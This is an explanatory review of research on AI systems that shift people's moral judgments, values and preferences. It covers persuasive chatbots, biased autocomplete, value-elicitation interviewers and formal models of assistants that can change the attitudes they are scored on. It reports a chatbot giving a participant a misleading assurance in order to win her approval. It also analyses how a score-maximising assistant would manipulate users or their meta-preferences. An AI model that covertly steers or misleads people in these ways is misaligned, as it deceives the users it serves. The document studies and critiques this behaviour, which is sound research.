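1. Take the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the harm isn't worth it, and subtract the share she rejects when it is. The result, *U*, measures her sensitivity to consequences.
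2. Divide the share she rejects when the harm is worth it by 1 − *U*. The result, *D*, measures her inclination to reject harm as such.

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that aren't worth it and six of the ten that are has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. *D* can't be calculated for someone who follows consequences every time, because 1 − *U* is then zero, and Lyu and colleagues excluded such people. The averages in the table include negative numbers, so the researchers evidently rescaled the results. On their scale, the standard deviation before the conversations was about 0.8.

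| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned from rules | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Reasoned from rules | Consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Reasoned from consequences | Rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Reasoned from consequences | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot argued from either rules or consequences, and strengthened people's inclination towards that approach with no reliable effect on the other. After two weeks, about 70% of the gain remained for rules and 80% for consequences. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. However, participants were judging the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have repeated an answer they remembered, as may also have happened in the Lund experiments with false records.

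A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the effect extended to questions the chatbots hadn't discussed. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies, ranging from freedom of choice on abortion to the torture of terrorists. The researchers estimated that the chatbot that reasoned from rules made people more inclined to follow rules, and that this lowered their agreement with ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. Most reductions were between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers found no such effect for the other chatbot.

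These are estimates of an indirect path. People were randomly assigned to chatbots, but the strength of the link between each person's inclinations and her views on policy was not randomly assigned. People who were already suspicious of new laws may also like rules.

### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

An AI system can also influence people while they write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (*Science Advances*, March 2026), reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a public issue while an AI assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should be allowed to vote.

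A survey afterwards found that participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale. Williams-Ceci pointed out in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that autocomplete suggestions already appear in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

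Most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and didn't notice the bias or the change in their own attitudes. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, with more than 1,500 people, most participants also didn't notice the bias. Mor Naaman, who worked on both, said in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". Writers feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

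The researchers tried warning people about the assistant's bias, either before or after the task. Neither warning reduced the effect, and "nothing helped", Naaman told Scientific American. A general warning may be hard to use because someone who knows the assistant is biased still has to decide whether each sentence makes a fair point, and she has no obvious reason to reject one that seems fair.

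The suggestions also had more effect when they appeared as people wrote than when people read similar suggestions as ordinary text. This resembles the difference between conversation and fixed text in the thinking-partner experiment. One explanation is that people come to believe what they have written, much as participants in the Lund experiments came to hold opinions they had defended as their own. But attitudes also shifted among people who didn't accept the suggestions, so writing the assistant's words can't be the whole explanation.

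The chatbot experiments offer less direct evidence about awareness. Teng and colleagues' participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the one that talked about cats and dogs, and found it about as convincing. The researchers infer that people didn't know it was influencing them. That doesn't follow, since a person can recognise an attempt to persuade her and still like whoever makes it. It is also unclear what the participants who chatted about pets meant by "convincing".

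In the thinking-partner experiment, participants gave seven ratings, including ratings of the AI's answers, intelligence, likeability and trustworthiness. Together, these explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people's priorities moved, which could be due to chance. People who had only read the fixed text rated the AI almost as highly as those who had talked with an AI. A developer monitoring user satisfaction would therefore have been unlikely to detect the shift in priorities.

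### Why the results seem to conflict

The results of these experiments appear to conflict in two ways. Conversations with a neutral AI changed people's priorities in one study but had no effect in the Hong Kong study. The effects disappeared by the next task in one study but lasted for two weeks in two others.

| Study | Models | Instructions to the AI | Comparison | What people judged | Later result |
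|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, 200 people | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash preview | Help people think, recommend nothing | Fixed AI text on the same dilemma | How far 19 portraits resembled them | No reliable difference by the next task |
| Teng and colleagues, 53 people | Doubao 1.5 Pro | Move the rating, hide the direction | Chat about something unrelated | The act they had discussed | Ratings still shifted after two weeks |
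| Lyu and colleagues, first experiment, 124 people | GPT-4o | Reason from rules or from consequences | The other chatbot | The 20 dilemmas they had discussed | Most of the gain left after two weeks |
| Wise and colleagues, 336 people | GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o (the paper names both) | Argue for cuts, argue for increases, or stay neutral | The other chatbots | Defence spending | No later measurement |

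The first disagreement comes mostly from two meanings of "neutral". In Hong Kong the neutral chats had nothing to do with the moral question, and talking about cats gives people no reason to change their opinion of nepotism. The thinking partners discussed the dilemma. They had no instruction to favour either side, but they still had to choose which considerations to mention first and which to spend time on. The Hong Kong experiment didn't include a chatbot that discussed the manager without trying to change the rating, which would have been a fairer comparison for them.

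The studies probably disagree about persistence for several reasons. In the two studies with lasting effects, chatbots argued in a particular direction and participants later answered questions about the same acts or dilemmas, so they could remember either the argument or their own answer. The thinking-partner experiment used a new dilemma and new portraits in each round, so participants had no earlier answer to repeat. Lyu and colleagues' participants also talked with the AI more, averaging about 49 exchanges over 20 dilemmas, compared with a typical five messages about one dilemma for Rahman and colleagues' participants.

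General priorities may also return to normal faster than a verdict on a particular case. If an assistant persuades Ruth that a colleague treated her unfairly, she may still think so next month, whereas ten minutes of thinking about her career will probably make it seem more pressing only until she turns to something else. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to discuss the same dilemma with a persuasive chatbot or a thinking partner, then asking about the dilemma and their general values immediately and two weeks later.

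Small samples make these results harder to judge. The Hong Kong figures for strictness come from only 26 people, and the thinking-partner experiment had 50 people in each group. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since these experiments, and the effects may not be the same size with those models.

### From shifted answers to shifted endorsements

The thinking-partner experiment is probably the most relevant to Ruth. Participants used the portraits to report what they are like, which is different from reporting what they would like to be like. Someone can recognise herself in a portrait of an ambitious person and wish she were less ambitious. To apply the result to endorsement, we have to assume that people consult whatever values are on their minds when they judge their own preferences. That seems plausible, especially for someone who has no settled view.

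Suppose Ruth spends ten minutes with an assistant discussing whether to apply for a promotion, and it then asks whether she approves of wanting to read in the evenings. With achievement on her mind, she may think of reading as self-improvement and say yes enthusiastically. If it had asked the next morning, she might have said that she works hard enough and deserves her videos. The assistant need not say anything in favour of books for her answer to change in this way. Because all three companies' models moved people in the same direction, switching between them wouldn't necessarily cancel the effect.

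Rahman and colleagues draw a similar lesson for systems that use AI conversations to find out what people value. They recommend measuring values before the conversation or independently of it, or asking again later. The simplest precaution for Ruth would be to ask about her evenings before discussing the promotion. Asking again later would also help, but only if she hasn't already acted on her first answer. If a half-hour shift in her preferences leads her to let the assistant lock her phone every evening for a year, it will keep affecting her long after the shift has passed.

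The later answer isn't necessarily the better one, though, since the conversation may have reminded Ruth of an ambition she usually ignores because she is tired. Similarly, a participant in Hong Kong who became stricter about the manager may have realised that the manager was being unfair to the colleagues he passed over. The chatbot may not have misled people even though it pushed them in both directions, because if the right rating is near the middle of the scale, both groups moved closer to it.

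The chatbot that reasoned from rules and the one that reasoned from consequences are harder to defend in this way. Their users started with similar views and moved apart on the same dilemmas. If those dilemmas have right answers, both groups are unlikely to have moved closer to them. Which way a person moved depended on which chatbot the researchers had assigned to her, and she might well have endorsed the change either way.

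## AI systems that ask people what they endorse

In those experiments, researchers recorded people's answers only to see how far the chatbots had moved them. Others have built AI systems to find out what people value, so that a model or a social media feed can follow the answer. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried an early system, Moral Graph Elicitation, on 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. One of its aims was for the people affected by an AI model to recognise and endorse the values the model is trained on.

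### How Moral Graph Elicitation works

Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl was considering an abortion. In another, a parent wanted a 10-year-old to do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the January 6th rioters had used. The participant said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and the process then had three steps:

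1. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed her about her answer. If she offered a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule protected, when she had lived by it, or whom she admired for living by it.
2. GPT-4 wrote a card that described her value as a short list of things she pays attention to when choosing. It was supposed to leave out anything that mattered to her only as a means to an end. She could ask for changes until she was satisfied.
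3. She read three stories, also by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. She said whether that person had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option.

If most people who read a story said yes, the system added a link recording the second value as wiser than the first in that kind of situation. The finished "moral graph" contained 85 values and 100 of these links. The researchers picked the winning values using PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages. It ranks a value highly if people judged it wiser than other highly ranked values.

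In one story about the homework, the narrator had wanted to instil discipline. She realises that she wanted it for the sake of achievement and personal growth, and concludes that curiosity can be a more powerful way to reach them. Participants agreed that she had become wiser.

A participant who approves the card describing her value comes close to endorsing that value, although she may only be confirming that the description is accurate. Her judgment of a story about a fictional person's change of values is less direct evidence, because it shows what she endorses only if she would judge a change in herself the same way.

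### What the participants approved

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed each person where their value ended up in the graph, next to one value that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise. Of those asked, 89% said their value's position was fair.

An appendix to the paper instead defines the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. Ruth could think it fair that her value lost and still prefer that value to the winner. The appendix's version would be much stronger evidence that people endorse the graph, but even then they answered just after learning that other participants had voted against them.

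The researchers compared these results with those of two groups of 300 people who used Pol.is, a website where people submit short comments and vote on each other's. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question about legitimacy that the researchers considered relevant. But participants' satisfaction doesn't show whether the interviewer recorded their values accurately or persuaded them to adopt the values it recorded, because people will feel well represented in either case.

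### Where an interviewer can shape the answer

An interviewer influences people partly by what it brings up. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot interviewed people about the feed they wanted. It suggested topics, tones and things to avoid, and people often repeated or even copied and pasted its suggestions. This saved them typing but made it hard to tell which preferences they would have mentioned on their own.

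Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, show how such suggestions can affect what a study appears to find. In their main experiment, 21 people watched a software agent in a simulated orchard and said whether it was behaving respectfully, and why. A language model then guessed which features of the agent's behaviour they were relying on and suggested others. The features people used ranged from whether the agent stayed on its own plot to whether it collected rubbish before picking apples. Seven people repeated the process, as the system asks people to do if their view has changed. Blair and colleagues write that the suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions of respect.

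A language model given a record of this dialogue predicted people's verdicts on new scenes with 68% accuracy. Without the reflective part of the dialogue, its accuracy was 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, and accuracy was 65% with the reflective part and 53% without it. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences.

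But the test used only verdicts that people gave after the dialogue. Suppose the system mentions rubbish to someone who had never thought about it, and she then judges every scene by the rubbish in it. The record will predict her verdicts well, because the dialogue gave her the criterion. Asking for some verdicts before the dialogue would have shown how often this happened.

An interviewer can also change the meaning of an answer by paraphrasing it. Klingefjord and colleagues print a chatbot's interview with a woman who began by calling abortion murder. She said she had matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. The chatbot replied that she seemed to value "the process of maturation and reflection". The chatbot's card eventually said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted this for Christians, but objected that encouraging people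 to follow other religions would violate her own.

The chatbot assured her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". This was misleading, since the graph exists to choose values for a shared model and her value did go into it. When she still said no, the chatbot asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value. The researchers present the interview as a success, but she approved the card only after the chatbot narrowed the question, and with a condition that the printed card doesn't mention.

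If GPT-4 judged that someone else had already expressed a participant's value, the system showed the participant that person's card at this stage, rather than one of their own, and asked how well it fitted. This limits near-duplicates in the graph, but the experiments with false records suggest that many people would accept a description that is only roughly right.

The system also decides which values people compare. GPT-4 groups values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of one another, and each participant sees the three stories closest to her own concerns. If no story compares rest with learning, the graph can't show that people would have chosen rest.

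Finally, an interviewer can strengthen a tentative first answer by agreeing with it. The chatbot told the woman that her faith journey had clearly been significant. If Ruth remarks in passing that she ought to read more, and an interviewer replies that learning is obviously central to her life and asks when it has mattered most, she will probably think of an example. By the end of the interview, she may see learning as a value she has long held.

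The table lists these influences and what Klingefjord and colleagues report about each.

| Possible influence | What the study checked |
|---|---|
| Considerations the chatbot raises | No comparison with a different interviewer or different questions |
| The chatbot's paraphrase | People could edit the card, and a survey asked whether their values expressed what they cared about |
| Someone else's card | 95% said the card represented them well |
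| Which values people compare | No test of other pairings |
| A story written to show improvement | Left for future work |
| Agreement with a first answer | No test |

### The case for robustness

Klingefjord and colleagues do give reasons for thinking that their method resists manipulation. They argue that people learn what a value requires them to notice only by living by it. A rousing speech can get someone to repeat a slogan, but it is harder to get her to describe choices she has never made. They also rated how ideological each person's opening message was, and found no connection with how well she later felt her values expressed what she cared about. (They claim this protection only against sincere people who repeat slogans, not against malicious ones.)

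This argument is more convincing about speeches than about the interviewer. The participant supplies the material for her card, but GPT-4 writes it, and it can produce a plausible list of what an honest or devout person notices even if she has never noticed those things. We would also expect the same survey result if the chatbot had persuaded the more ideological participants.

The researchers were also encouraged that the graph of people's verdicts contained only one small cycle. In a cycle, people might judge curiosity wiser than discipline, family harmony wiser than curiosity, and discipline wiser than family harmony. A confused set of verdicts might contain many of these. But GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. If it consistently favours some values over others and readers tend to agree with a good story, the graph will be nearly free of cycles whatever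 people think.

It would be easy to write the homework story in reverse. A mother who has always relied on her son's curiosity notices that he gives up whenever something gets difficult. She realises that children enjoy what they are good at, that they get good at things by practising, and that his curiosity needed discipline. Suppose 75% of readers say that the mother in the original story became wiser, and 70% of a similar group say the same of this one. Then at least 45% of people would approve of both changes, and the direction of the link would depend on which story GPT-4 wrote. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report trying this. They say that an obvious drawback of the method is that the model's bias can affect it, and that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using participants' own accounts of how their values changed instead.

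Another of their results may be a sign that people agree too easily. Participants saw a mixture of cards and picked the ones they thought would be wise to apply to their chosen question. They picked 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for the other two questions. The researchers infer that the values carry over to new situations. But the cards may be so agreeable that people approve of them almost regardless of the question.

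In the 60 conversations where people mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts. They may be right, but only 22% of those conversations produced the value, and GPT-4 may tend to write stories in which people learn to respect autonomy.

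### Recognising oneself in an AI's description

Researchers can avoid leading questions about values by having an AI infer people's values from conversation. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat for about a month with "Day", a chatbot instructed to get to know a friend. Its instructions didn't mention values. In a later interview, the participants judged what an AI had inferred about them. Thirteen of the 20 ended the study agreeing that AI can understand human values.

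Participants also compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on a 57-item questionnaire they had filled in and the other on an AI's guesses at their answers. Fifteen preferred the questionnaire chart. So at least eight of the 13 who thought AI could understand human values had preferred that chart to the AI's. Yun and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation may sway people's judgement whether or not it is accurate.

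The study also included a check that other systems could copy. One version of an AI answered questions as the participant would, and another answered as her opposite would. Participants rated how much each answer was like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing which version had written it. On questions they had written themselves, the imitation's answers averaged 4.83 and the opposite's 2.27. On whether community bonds matter more than individual freedom, the averages were 4.95 and 3.10, and some people recognised themselves in both kinds of answer. If Ruth would accept both a card saying she values learning and one saying she values switching off, her approval of either reveals little.

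However, the questionnaire told people to answer according to who they are, not who they would like to be. As in the thinking-partner experiment, people may have recognised a value as their own without endorsing it.

### Approving a description and approving what it produces

People can approve of every line in a description and still dislike what a system produces from it. This happened in an early version of Popowski and colleagues' study, which had 102 participants. Each wrote a short description of a feed they would like. The chatbot then interviewed some of them and wrote a much longer description for each. The system used both descriptions to select posts from the social network Bluesky.

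The interviewed participants overwhelmingly added new preferences to their descriptions and approved of them. They also liked 67% of the posts in feeds based on the interviews, compared with 60% in feeds based on their own short descriptions. But when they compared whole feeds, 40% preferred the interview-based feed and 38% preferred the one based on their short description.

One participant had asked for positive posts that would help them enjoy life and learn. The interview turned this into a long description centred on learning about fashion, and the participant preferred the original feed because it had more positive posts. The longer description may have been accurate, but it gave too little weight to what they cared about most.

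Ruth might tell an interviewer that she likes history, dry humour and long articles, and dislikes politics. If she mainly needs to laugh after a day of looking after her father, a feed that gives all four preferences equal weight will disappoint her. She will probably also picture a good article when she approves of "long articles about history", but the system can only choose from what people have posted. Her reaction to the feed reflects both problems, so it is stronger evidence than her approval of a description of her preferences.

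Popowski and colleagues then told the chatbot to avoid being too specific, and changed the interview so that people rated how important each preference was. They tested the new version with 400 people. Half had the interview, and the other half rewrote their descriptions using written advice about what to consider.

| Which feed people preferred | After an interview | After written advice |
|---|---|---|
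| The new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| The feed from their first description | 29% | 28% |

The improved interview helped modestly more than the written advice. People who had the interview also liked 56% of the posts in the new feed, compared with 50% in the original.

However, they may not have judged both feeds by the standards they arrived with. People who had been through the interview gave lower ratings to posts from their original descriptions than people who had only read the advice. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made them more exacting. If so, it changed the standard by which they judged its results, and some of its success came from satisfying wants it had helped to create. But people rated the two feeds side by side, so the original may also have seemed worse by comparison. The researchers add that people may have guessed which feed was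 which and favoured the one they had worked harder on.

People who had the interview also rated their own performance on the task higher, at 17.1 out of 20 against 15.1 for those with written advice. They gave these ratings while the system was still generating the feeds, so the ratings aren't evidence that the interviews produced good feeds. Moral Graph Elicitation, a larger-scale method, also lacks evidence about its results. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on their graph, and say they don't know whether people will prefer using such a model.

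The feed study measured first-order preferences between feeds within a single session. Ruth could prefer the new feed that day and still wish, a month later, that she had not made her phone more interesting.

### Recommendations based on people's ideals

Some recommendation systems try to account from the start for what people wish they preferred. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta and colleagues, 2023) compared recommendations based on people's actual preferences with recommendations based on the preferences they ideally wanted to have. It is one of the few studies in which recommendations were based on something close to a second-order preference. In an experiment with 6,488 people, those who got recommendations based on their ideal preferences clicked somewhat less, but they were more likely to feel better off and to consider their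 time well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service.

People may describe their ideals according to what sounds respectable. If Ruth says she would ideally watch documentaries because she thinks she ought to say so, the system will recommend them. For the same reason, she may then say that her time was well spent. Social desirability bias could therefore affect both the ideal and the rating that seems to confirm it.

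Willingness to pay is more informative if people have to hand over the money. Ruth gives up nothing by telling a researcher that she would pay £5 a month, but if she pays, she has to give up something else she wants. Even then, she may be paying to feel like someone who watches documentaries, as people pay for gyms they don't visit. That explanation becomes less likely if she renews after three months of watching them.

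Later satisfaction helps to distinguish an ideal that Ruth holds from one that she only admires. After a few weeks, researchers could have someone unconnected with the service ask her how satisfied she is and offer her a free choice between the two kinds of recommendation. If she keeps the documentaries when nobody is watching, a wish to seem respectable is a poor explanation for her choice. If she switches back to videos, the researchers still have to ask whether she has given up the ideal or failed to live up to it, because her viewing history would look the same either way.

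### What a better trial would need

A trial of an AI elicitor should record what people think before the interview, except for a group questioned only afterwards. The researchers could then assign people at random to one of two chatbots. The chatbots might use different models, or the same model but open with different considerations, such as rest or learning. If 60% of people endorse wanting to read after one interview and 40% after the other, the choice of interviewer has a large effect on the result.

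Different companies' models may share a bias, as they seemed to in the thinking-partner experiment, so the trial also needs a comparison without AI. A trained human interviewer would show whether the effect is peculiar to AI, and a printed form that takes the same amount of time would show what people conclude when nobody responds to them. Another possibility is to ask for more choices and fewer reasons. In Blair and colleagues' study of self-driving cars, a small neural network that learned from 30 of a person's own verdicts predicted the rest with 79% accuracy, better than the model that had the dialogue. (In the orchard it managed only 59%, so this won't always work.)

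If the system uses stories, half the participants should read a version of each story in which the change runs the other way, and another writer should check that both versions are equally persuasive. A link between two values would count only if people approved of the change clearly more often in one direction than in the other. The system could also show each person a card that is probably wrong about her, to test how readily she accepts descriptions of herself.

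The researchers should ask participants again a few weeks later, using a neutral form that doesn't quote the earlier interview. In the meantime, participants would use the feed or phone lock their answers produced, and be able to switch it off. At the end, the researchers should ask separately whether participants like the result, whether it matches what they said, and whether they approve of having the preference it serves.

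Such a trial would need roughly 400 people per interviewer to finish it to have a good chance of detecting a fall in endorsement from 60% to 50%. It would have to start with more, because some won't come back. It still couldn't detect adaptation, since Leela would probably give every interviewer the same answer.

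## Formal models of an AI that can change the attitudes it is scored on

A trial can measure how far an AI interviewer moves people's answers, but it can't determine whether a developer should train the AI on people's answers from before or after it influenced them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. The model contains no data about people, but it shows what an AI would do if it maximised a given score perfectly.

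In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

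### Putting the attitude inside the model

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s*′ with some probability. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) then gives the AI a score. The AI looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes its expected total score. Because *R* stays the same throughout, the model doesn't include changes in what people want.

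The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds θ, the person's attitude, in a broad sense that includes her beliefs and moods. This makes two differences:

1. The score depends on the attitude. *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ) is the rating that a person with attitude θ gives to a step, and two attitudes can rate the same step differently.
2. The AI's action affects the next attitude as well as the next state. Given *s*ₜ, θₜ and *a*ₜ, the model gives the probability of each combination of *s*ₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁.

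If Ruth's assistant shows her an absorbing serial tonight, that changes what she watches and may change how she rates another episode tomorrow.

Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by the standards of every attitude a person could come to have. In one such case, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary views. Bob rates a step with exposure at −100 and a step without it at 10 when he holds his ordinary views, but at 100 and −100 when he is a conspiracy theorist.

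### Eight ways to choose whose rating counts

The developer has to decide which of the person's attitudes to score each step by. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing and work out what the AI would do in several small examples.

The most familiar answer scores each step by the attitude the person has at the time, which is roughly what a recommender does when it maximises clicks over a long period. With Bob, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, while doing nothing scores 10 per step. Over three steps, exposure totals 100 and doing nothing totals 30, so the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist. The same reasoning applies whenever the new attitude lasts and gives higher ratings on average, because over a long enough period the higher ratings outweigh any initial loss.

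A developer could make the AI consider only the current step. It would then have no reason to influence Bob, because the gains from doing so come later. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and makes people distrust tomorrow's recommendations, and an AI that considers only the current step ignores that later distrust. The developer could instead keep the long period but allow only policies that let a person's attitudes develop as they would have without the AI. This forbids all influence, including good influence, and in most of the examples it leaves the AI with nothing to do.

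Other answers use a single attitude to rate the whole sequence. Using the last one has some appeal because people often judge better in hindsight, and it resembles the usual method of training chatbots on people's comparisons of finished replies. But it limits the AI least of all the options, since it ignores the views a person held before the AI changed her. In Bob's case, even one exposure is worthwhile, because he rates it at 100 once he has changed.

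Scoring the AI by Bob's first attitude protects him if he starts with ordinary views. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one, and if he drifts back to ordinary views by chance, it exposes him to conspiracy theories again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The rule also doesn't reliably prevent change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The AI urges him to become a poet and keeps him one, because it is scored only by his original ambition.

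The developer could also treat one attitude as correct, such as the one a person would have if she were fully informed, but then the developer has made the difficult choice himself. Or the ratings could come from the attitudes the person would have had without the AI. That allows for the ways attitudes change as people grow up, but gives the AI no credit for helping someone reach a better attitude than she would have reached alone.

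The last answer permits a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every attitude the person could come to hold. Among those policies, it rules out any for which another scores higher under one attitude and no lower under the rest. The AI may then influence people in ways that all their possible selves would accept, but there may be no such ways.

| Attitude that rates each step | Bob, starting with ordinary views | Derek, starting with his ambition |
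|---|---|---|
| The one held at that step | Turns him | Leaves him alone |
| The one held at that step, looking no further ahead | Leaves him alone | Urges him into poetry |
| The one held at that step, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| The last | Turns him | Urges him into poetry until the last step |
| The first | Leaves him alone | Urges him into poetry |
| Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Urges him into poetry |
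| One the developer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| All he could reach | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Only the two most cautious rules spare both men whatever the developer picks, and they do it by choosing inaction.

### Two policies and two attitudes

A smaller example shows why asking people for their approval afterwards doesn't help. Suppose Ruth is glad to spend an hour on the phone with friends each evening (attitude *A*). Under policy N, her assistant doesn't interfere. Under policy S, it plays her one video after another until she finds her friends tiresome and wants only the videos (attitude *B*).

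| | Policy N | Policy S |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from attitude *A* | 6 | 2 |
| Rating from attitude *B* | 1 | 9 |
| Attitude she ends with | *A* | *B* |

If the developer scores the assistant by the attitude Ruth ends with, N earns 6 from *A* and S earns 9 from *B*, so the assistant shifts her attitude. If he scores it by her initial attitude, N earns 6 and S earns 2, so the assistant leaves her attitude unchanged.

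Suppose he asks her afterwards whether she approves of what the assistant did. After N she still has attitude *A* and prefers N, 6 to 2. After S she has attitude *B* and prefers S, 9 to 1. She approves either way, so her approval of S is no evidence that S was the better policy.

The comparison of 9 with 6 is also doubtful because the numbers come from different attitudes. If the person tends to give higher marks under *B*, the developer might halve those ratings to 0.5 and 4.5. Scoring by the final attitude then favours N, 6 to 4.5, although each attitude still ranks the policies as before. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons between a person's different selves make sense.

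The starting attitude may not always be the safer standard. Suppose the person is Leela, and attitude *A* is her gladness that she doesn't mind eating last. Under N, an assistant on her phone answers questions about crop prices and never mentions meals. Under S, it explains how much food she needs and puts her in touch with women who eat with their families, and she comes to want the same. Judged by *A*, N scores 6 and S scores 2, because S would bring quarrels and wants that she considers unbecoming in a wife. Judged by *B*, N scores 1 and S scores 9.

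Scoring by Leela's starting attitude now protects an attitude that her deprivation produced. If a visit to her sister's household made her begin to mind the deprivation, the assistant could even raise its score by persuading her to accept it again.

No rule that relies on these numbers can treat the two women differently:

1. The ratings, and the effect of each policy on the attitude, are the same for Ruth and Leela.
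2. A rule that uses only this information therefore chooses the same policy for both.
3. If S is wrong for Ruth and right for Leela, the rule is wrong about one of them.

Carroll and colleagues make this argument by pairing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI fitness trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do now but will be glad she did once she has energy. The numbers in her example are the same as in Bob's. Someone could reply that nudging Diana is also wrong because she is entitled to spend her evening on the couch, but that reply is harder to make about Leela, who is underweight.

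A better reply is that the model leaves things out. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on these omissions. One could add to the model how Leela came by her attitude, what she believes about food and how much she weighs. But someone must then decide which of these facts matter and how much, and Elster, Colburn, Nussbaum and Khader disagree about that. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, describes the task as ensuring that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. A rule that resists all change would avoid causing illegitimate changes but would also prevent legitimate ones.

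### Letting meta-preferences decide

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose taking into account what people want their preferences to be. They criticise earlier technical remedies, such as penalising a recommender for "unnatural" shifts in its users' preferences, for ignoring whether users welcome those shifts.

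This is also why they don't ban all influence. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. A recommender that gradually changed this taste would help its user, while one that never changed tastes could trap people in preferences they want to lose.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that people have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone might be happy to learn to like mushrooms by cooking them but object to hidden advertising that had the same result. They also warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference. So if Ruth mildly wishes she preferred reading but loves her videos, her wish alone doesn't give the assistant permission to change what she likes.

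The dynamic-reward model cannot directly represent such wishes, because its ratings apply to what happens in the world and not to changes from one attitude to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding ratings of those changes might help. In the example, we could add a separate rating, made under attitude *A*, of the change to *B*. The person who dislikes mushrooms would rate the change positively and Ruth would rate it negatively, so the rule would correctly permit the first change and forbid the second.

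Leela would also give a negative rating, so a rule that follows her meta-preference forbids the assistant to change her. But the problem with relying on what she wants also applies to relying on what she approves of wanting.

Asking about the process might work better. The health visitor could ask whether Leela would like to know how much food a woman needs, even if knowing might make her discontented with her meals. Many people who are content with a preference would still say that they don't want it to depend on a mistake. If Leela says yes, the assistant may tell her the facts but not flatter or frighten her. But she might say no, perhaps because she can't change her meals and knowing would only make her unhappier.

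### When the AI can change the meta-preference too

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could aim to change people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with apparent permission. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not her wish to be healthy. Still, they say nobody knows how easy it would be to change meta-preferences. Conversations with AI have shifted people's ratings of their values within minutes.

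Suppose Ruth's assistant spends a week telling her that interesting people are always open to new tastes. It then asks whether she would mind developing one, she says she wouldn't, and it starts policy S. The assistant has obeyed the rule. The developer could require it to respect her preferences about how her meta-preferences change, but the assistant could influence those too, which leads to the same regress as in Frankfurt's hierarchy.

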